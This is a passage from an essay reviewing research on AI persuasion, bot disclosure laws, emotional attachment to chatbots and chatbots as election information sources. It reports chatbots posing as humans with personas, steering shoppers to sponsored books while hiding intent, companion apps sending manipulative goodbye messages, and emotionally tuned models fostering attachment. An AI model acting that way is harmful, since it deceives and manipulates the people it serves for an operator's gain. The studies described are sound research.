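Openness does help researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues could retrain open models and see exactly which changes made them persuasive. In the same experiment, they took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. But anyone with modest resources could do the same and would not have to show the result to anybody. Only one person reads a private chat, so others can't correct it the way Wikipedia's editors can correct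 a false article that everyone reads.

### The disclosure rule

People would hardly need a law requiring bots to identify themselves if they could spot bots on their own. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute text conversations with 284 participants, in which a judge talked to a human and an AI at the same time and then decided which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. Judges who often used chatbots were not consistently better at the task, which is further weak evidence against LeCun's view that people adapt.

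These judges also knew that one of the two was a machine. Someone arguing about Ukraine has no such warning, although a longer argument would give the bot more chances to make a revealing mistake.

A bot posing as a person may have to give up what makes it argue better than the best people. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, people found it more human, but its advantage over the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that beat them, disappeared. A bot limited in this way would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

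Labels do not seem to reduce persuasion much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the message was written by an expert AI, told others that it was written by a human expert, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers, though, reacted worse to an AI label than to a human one, contrary to what LeCun's remarks about the over-65s would suggest.

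Other researchers disagree. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment where people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. But people's opinion of an argument doesn't reliably show whether it changed their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change itself. The December 2025 studies support their result, because participants changed their views even though the researchers had told all of them that they were talking to an AI. In the Nature study, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

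Harari, however, argued that people who cannot tell whether they are talking to a human cannot have a meaningful public conversation, not that a label would make bots less convincing. A label would help with the problem he described. It would tell people when they are wasting their time trying to change a bot's mind, and how many of their fellow citizens really hold an opinion. Lemieux raised the question of numbers in reply to a reader, asking what would happen if 100 million bots began to argue online that QAnon was right. Even if none of the bots made a good argument, people might conclude that half the country believed it.

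The law now partly does what Harari proposed. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. These laws work well enough on identifiable companies, but they do much less about the kind of bot Harari had in mind, such as an open model that someone gives a slangy persona and runs on a forum.

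Harari offered a better idea on 24 May 2023, in a debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the institute Mila. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) reports that he called for laws against counterfeiting humans, like the laws against counterfeiting money. The comparison is useful because nobody expects forgers to label their own banknotes as fake. Instead, the state punishes the forgers it catches and makes real notes hard to copy.

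A disclosure rule on its own relies on forgers to label their own fakes. Harari's other suggestion in Montreal was to verify real people by having them sign up for social media in person, on paper. This would make fake citizens much more expensive to create. It would also hinder the anonymous speech that dissidents and whistleblowers depend on, and a registered human could still paste in whatever a chatbot wrote.

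### Permission to release

Harari's other main proposal was to require developers to get approval before releasing powerful AI, as drug companies must before selling new drugs. Despite their quarrel, LeCun partly agreed. He opposed any pause in research but told Le Point that products should go through "some certification process" before they reach the market.

Only Lemieux objected to the whole idea. He called it a "tragic illusion" that a state in control of AI would protect people from the robots, because it might use them against people who disobey. He believed the risk would be much lower if AI stayed free and many people and institutions shared it.

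Harari had already argued in Montreux that unregulated AI would favour autocrats. In Montreal he added that authoritarian governments believe they are infallible, while democracies have checks and balances to find and correct mistakes. That explains why he would trust a democratic regulator, but Lemieux worried about what happens when a strongman inherits it. An agency that can withhold approval from a chatbot could do so because of the chatbot's politics.

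Leaving AI free doesn't necessarily spread power, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies supplying those models could still decide which positions the models will argue for. Lemieux's case therefore depends on open models, which bring back the problem of a persuasive bot running on a laptop.

American states have chosen milder rules than Harari wanted, ones that do not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

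Requiring permission before release might not have caught the persuasive bots. Much of their power came from instructions and extra training that people can add after release, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because of their training alone. A regulator could test a model's persuasiveness at release and learn little about how a campaign would be using it a month later.

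## Do people become attached to chatbots, and can that be used to steer them?

For fake intimacy to work as Harari fears, people have to become attached to an AI that feels nothing for them, the attachment has to make them trust it, and whoever controls the AI has to use that trust to win votes or sell products. There is good evidence that some people become attached, but very little evidence that attachment makes them easier to steer. Chatbots can also steer people who feel nothing for them.

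### The engineer who risked his job

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, but was interested that he had risked a lucrative job for the chatbot. Harari asked what else AI could induce people to do if it could induce that.

The case is striking because Lemoine was an engineer who knew he was dealing with software. But he also believed the software was sentient, which gave him a moral reason to speak up whether or not he was fond of it. People risk their jobs over the treatment of laboratory animals they have never met. So Lemoine's mistaken belief may explain his actions better than intimacy does.

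Nobody was using Lemoine's feelings to steer him, either. Google controlled LaMDA, and his campaign was a nuisance to the company. Harari also picked the case because it was unusual, so we can't infer from it how many other people talked to LaMDA without becoming attached.

### How common is attachment?

Surveys mostly record what people use chatbots for, which is only a rough guide to how they feel about them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. According to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% had used a chatbot for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had sought emotional support from one. Few people said chatbots affected their happiness or relationships.

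British figures are higher, but they come from a broader question than Pew's. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of those who used AI this way used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not apps designed for companionship.

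Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. But according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), 80% of the users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 67% found AI conversations less satisfying than human ones.

A later survey gets closer to attachment. Common Sense Media (2026) questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI. Just over a third of those users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people. The share of all children who feel this way is therefore about

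0.86 × 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 7%,

or two in a class of 28.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users objected, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry.

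OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since people on free accounts could no longer choose it.

Not all of the protesters were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorted 1,482 posts about the first removal and found emotional attachment in 27% and practical dependence, such as work built around the model, in 13%. Only 611 posts fitted any of the study's categories, and about two-thirds of those expressed attachment. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X and found that people also called the replacement inadequate and OpenAI's decisions unreasonable.

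The campaign looks like the Lemoine case on a larger scale, with people taking a chatbot's side against its owner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Yet this attachment gave OpenAI little control. The company wanted its users to move to GPT-5, and the most devoted ones refused. They also knew that GPT-4o was an AI, so the disclosure duties that now apply to companion chatbots would not have prevented their attachment.

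Harari told Klein in May 2026 that AI companies are racing to make people attached to chatbots. OpenAI is a partial exception, since Wu notes that it presented lower "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. Kirk and colleagues found a wider trend that fits Harari's claim better. Across the 100 models they tested, released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

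### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial of how regular chatbot use affects people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice), which made nine groups.

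People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier during the month may have led them to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. People who used the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those who used plain text, though the advantages of voice faded with heavy use.

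Kirk and colleagues tested Harari's worry more directly by varying how hard the AI tried to be a friend. They took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, and found a direction *v* in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then changed the activity *h* at each step to

*h* + λ*v*,

where λ ran from −1, for a cold and formal chatbot, to +1, for one that joked, confided and claimed feelings. The 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

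At first, people rated the friendly, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment did not fade with it. The friendly versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and the feeling of being understood by 10 points. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimated that friendly versions caused one extra case for every 23 people. A month of using the friendly versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

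The effect of friendliness on attachment peaked at a moderate setting of λ = 0.5 and fell at the maximum, where people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

In the trial, a chatbot's friendliness alone also moved people slightly towards Lemoine's view. After a month with a friendly version, their belief that AI really is conscious was about 5 points higher than that of people who had talked to a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

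### Does attachment make people easier to steer?

The trial offers only a hint about whether attachment can be used to steer people. It measured reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Friendly versions raised reliance by 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. People did not find the friendly versions more helpful. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot that people saw as a friend could sell them anything or win their vote.

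Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied trust in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people that a fictional city needed flood barriers and that experts recommended a certain budget. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Some participants got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis, and some got explanations tailored to their job or hobbies.

People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to change their minds, as Harari would expect. But warmth did not work by increasing trust, and the plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. In every group, most of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. A few emojis in one conversation are a weak test of how months of friendship with a chatbot would affect people.

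Companion apps are the clearest example of companies exploiting emotions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that the apps often send manipulative messages when users say goodbye, and that these messages can increase activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. The apps make commercial use of what looks like intimacy, but the messages worked by provoking curiosity and annoyance at the manipulation. They kept people in the app rather than changing what they bought elsewhere or how they voted.

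Chatbots can steer people's choices without any friendship. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than chance. The figure was similar, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

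A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had promoted. But the stakes were low, since participants did not pay for the book and roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to keeping it.

In politics, too, the bots in the December 2025 persuasion experiments changed the views of people who had only just met them, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. None of these studies shows anyone using a person's attachment to a chatbot to sell them a product or win their vote, so the evidence for this part of Harari's warning is very thin. He could still be right about the long run. He told Klein that a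 best friend who drops little hints over many months can change someone's mind when an article can't, and no trial has lasted long enough to test that.

### Children, and the user's own aims

In the same interview, Harari shifted his worry from votes and purchases to childhood. He said that at 50 he would bring decades of human relationships to any relationship with an AI. But a child who spends more time each day with an AI than with parents or friends would learn what a relationship is from the AI, and might later struggle with people who are not always focused on them. He now thinks the real danger is "millions of A.I. boyfriends and girlfriends" changing the psychology of the next generation.

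In this version, the harm would occur even if nobody used the AI to sell or campaign. It is also much harder to test. The OpenAI and Kirk trials lasted four weeks, and their participants' ideas about relationships had mostly formed before chatbots existed. Common Sense Media found that children who use AI at least weekly are more likely to report loneliness, but lonely children may turn to it more. Harari said that nobody has any idea what the consequences will be.

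Klein shared some of the worry. He said chatbots are designed to make people attached to them, for example by saying "I" and offering an "honest opinion", and that he could feel this working on him. But he pointed out that a chatbot, unlike a social media feed, can serve its user's own aims. He can tell it to be brief or to stop flattering him, and he thought it would be better to be manipulated towards his own goals than away from them. Harari agreed that the potential was enormous but doubted that AIs would keep to the goals people gave them.

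Kirk and colleagues' results partly support Klein. People came to like the cold versions more over the month, so someone who asks for less flattery may well end up happy with the choice. But companies often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing.

### The oracle

Harari's other route to influence, in which people treat AI as an all-knowing oracle, doesn't depend on attachment. About half of US adults now use chatbots and a quarter do so daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Some 42% use them to search for information, but only 13% for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so many people get answers from AI without setting out to. No single AI serves as the oracle yet, although ChatGPT comes closest, with 44% of adults using it.

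Chatbots make mistakes, but they have been better for public debate than Harari's essay suggests. In August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published a test in which researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots often praised the questioner's patriotism while rejecting the theory. The chatbots were terrible at recognising AI-generated images, including their own.

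Other tests had broadly similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ordinary voter questions, which are easier, and found that factual errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI fell from 7–8% in late 2025 to zero in early 2026. Even then, ChatGPT left candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. In Brazil, however, the campaign group Ekō found major chatbots spreading false information and recommending candidates before the 2026 elections, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

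Klein suggested that AI might bring people back towards consensus answers after years of social media dividing them. Harari thought there was a chance of this, because it is hard to train an AI to lie about one subject without making it worse at others. He said a government could do this for a few subjects, but not for many. Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot's answers without changing the model. The elections analyst Isabel Linzer says in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that campaigns already format their material so that chatbots will draw on it.

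Harari thought AI would become an oracle that threatened both Google and the advertising industry. So far, Google has put AI answers at the top of its own search page and sold advertisements in them. These advertisements appeared on desktop in May 2025 and had reached eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at an annual rate of about $100 million.

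Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models, when their operator nudged them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In its own tests on twelve models, a short request for a comparison table was enough to counter the sponsored recommendation. This gives some support to Klein's view that a chatbot can serve its user, but people have to suspect a sales pitch before they think to ask for a table, and most of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers never noticed one.
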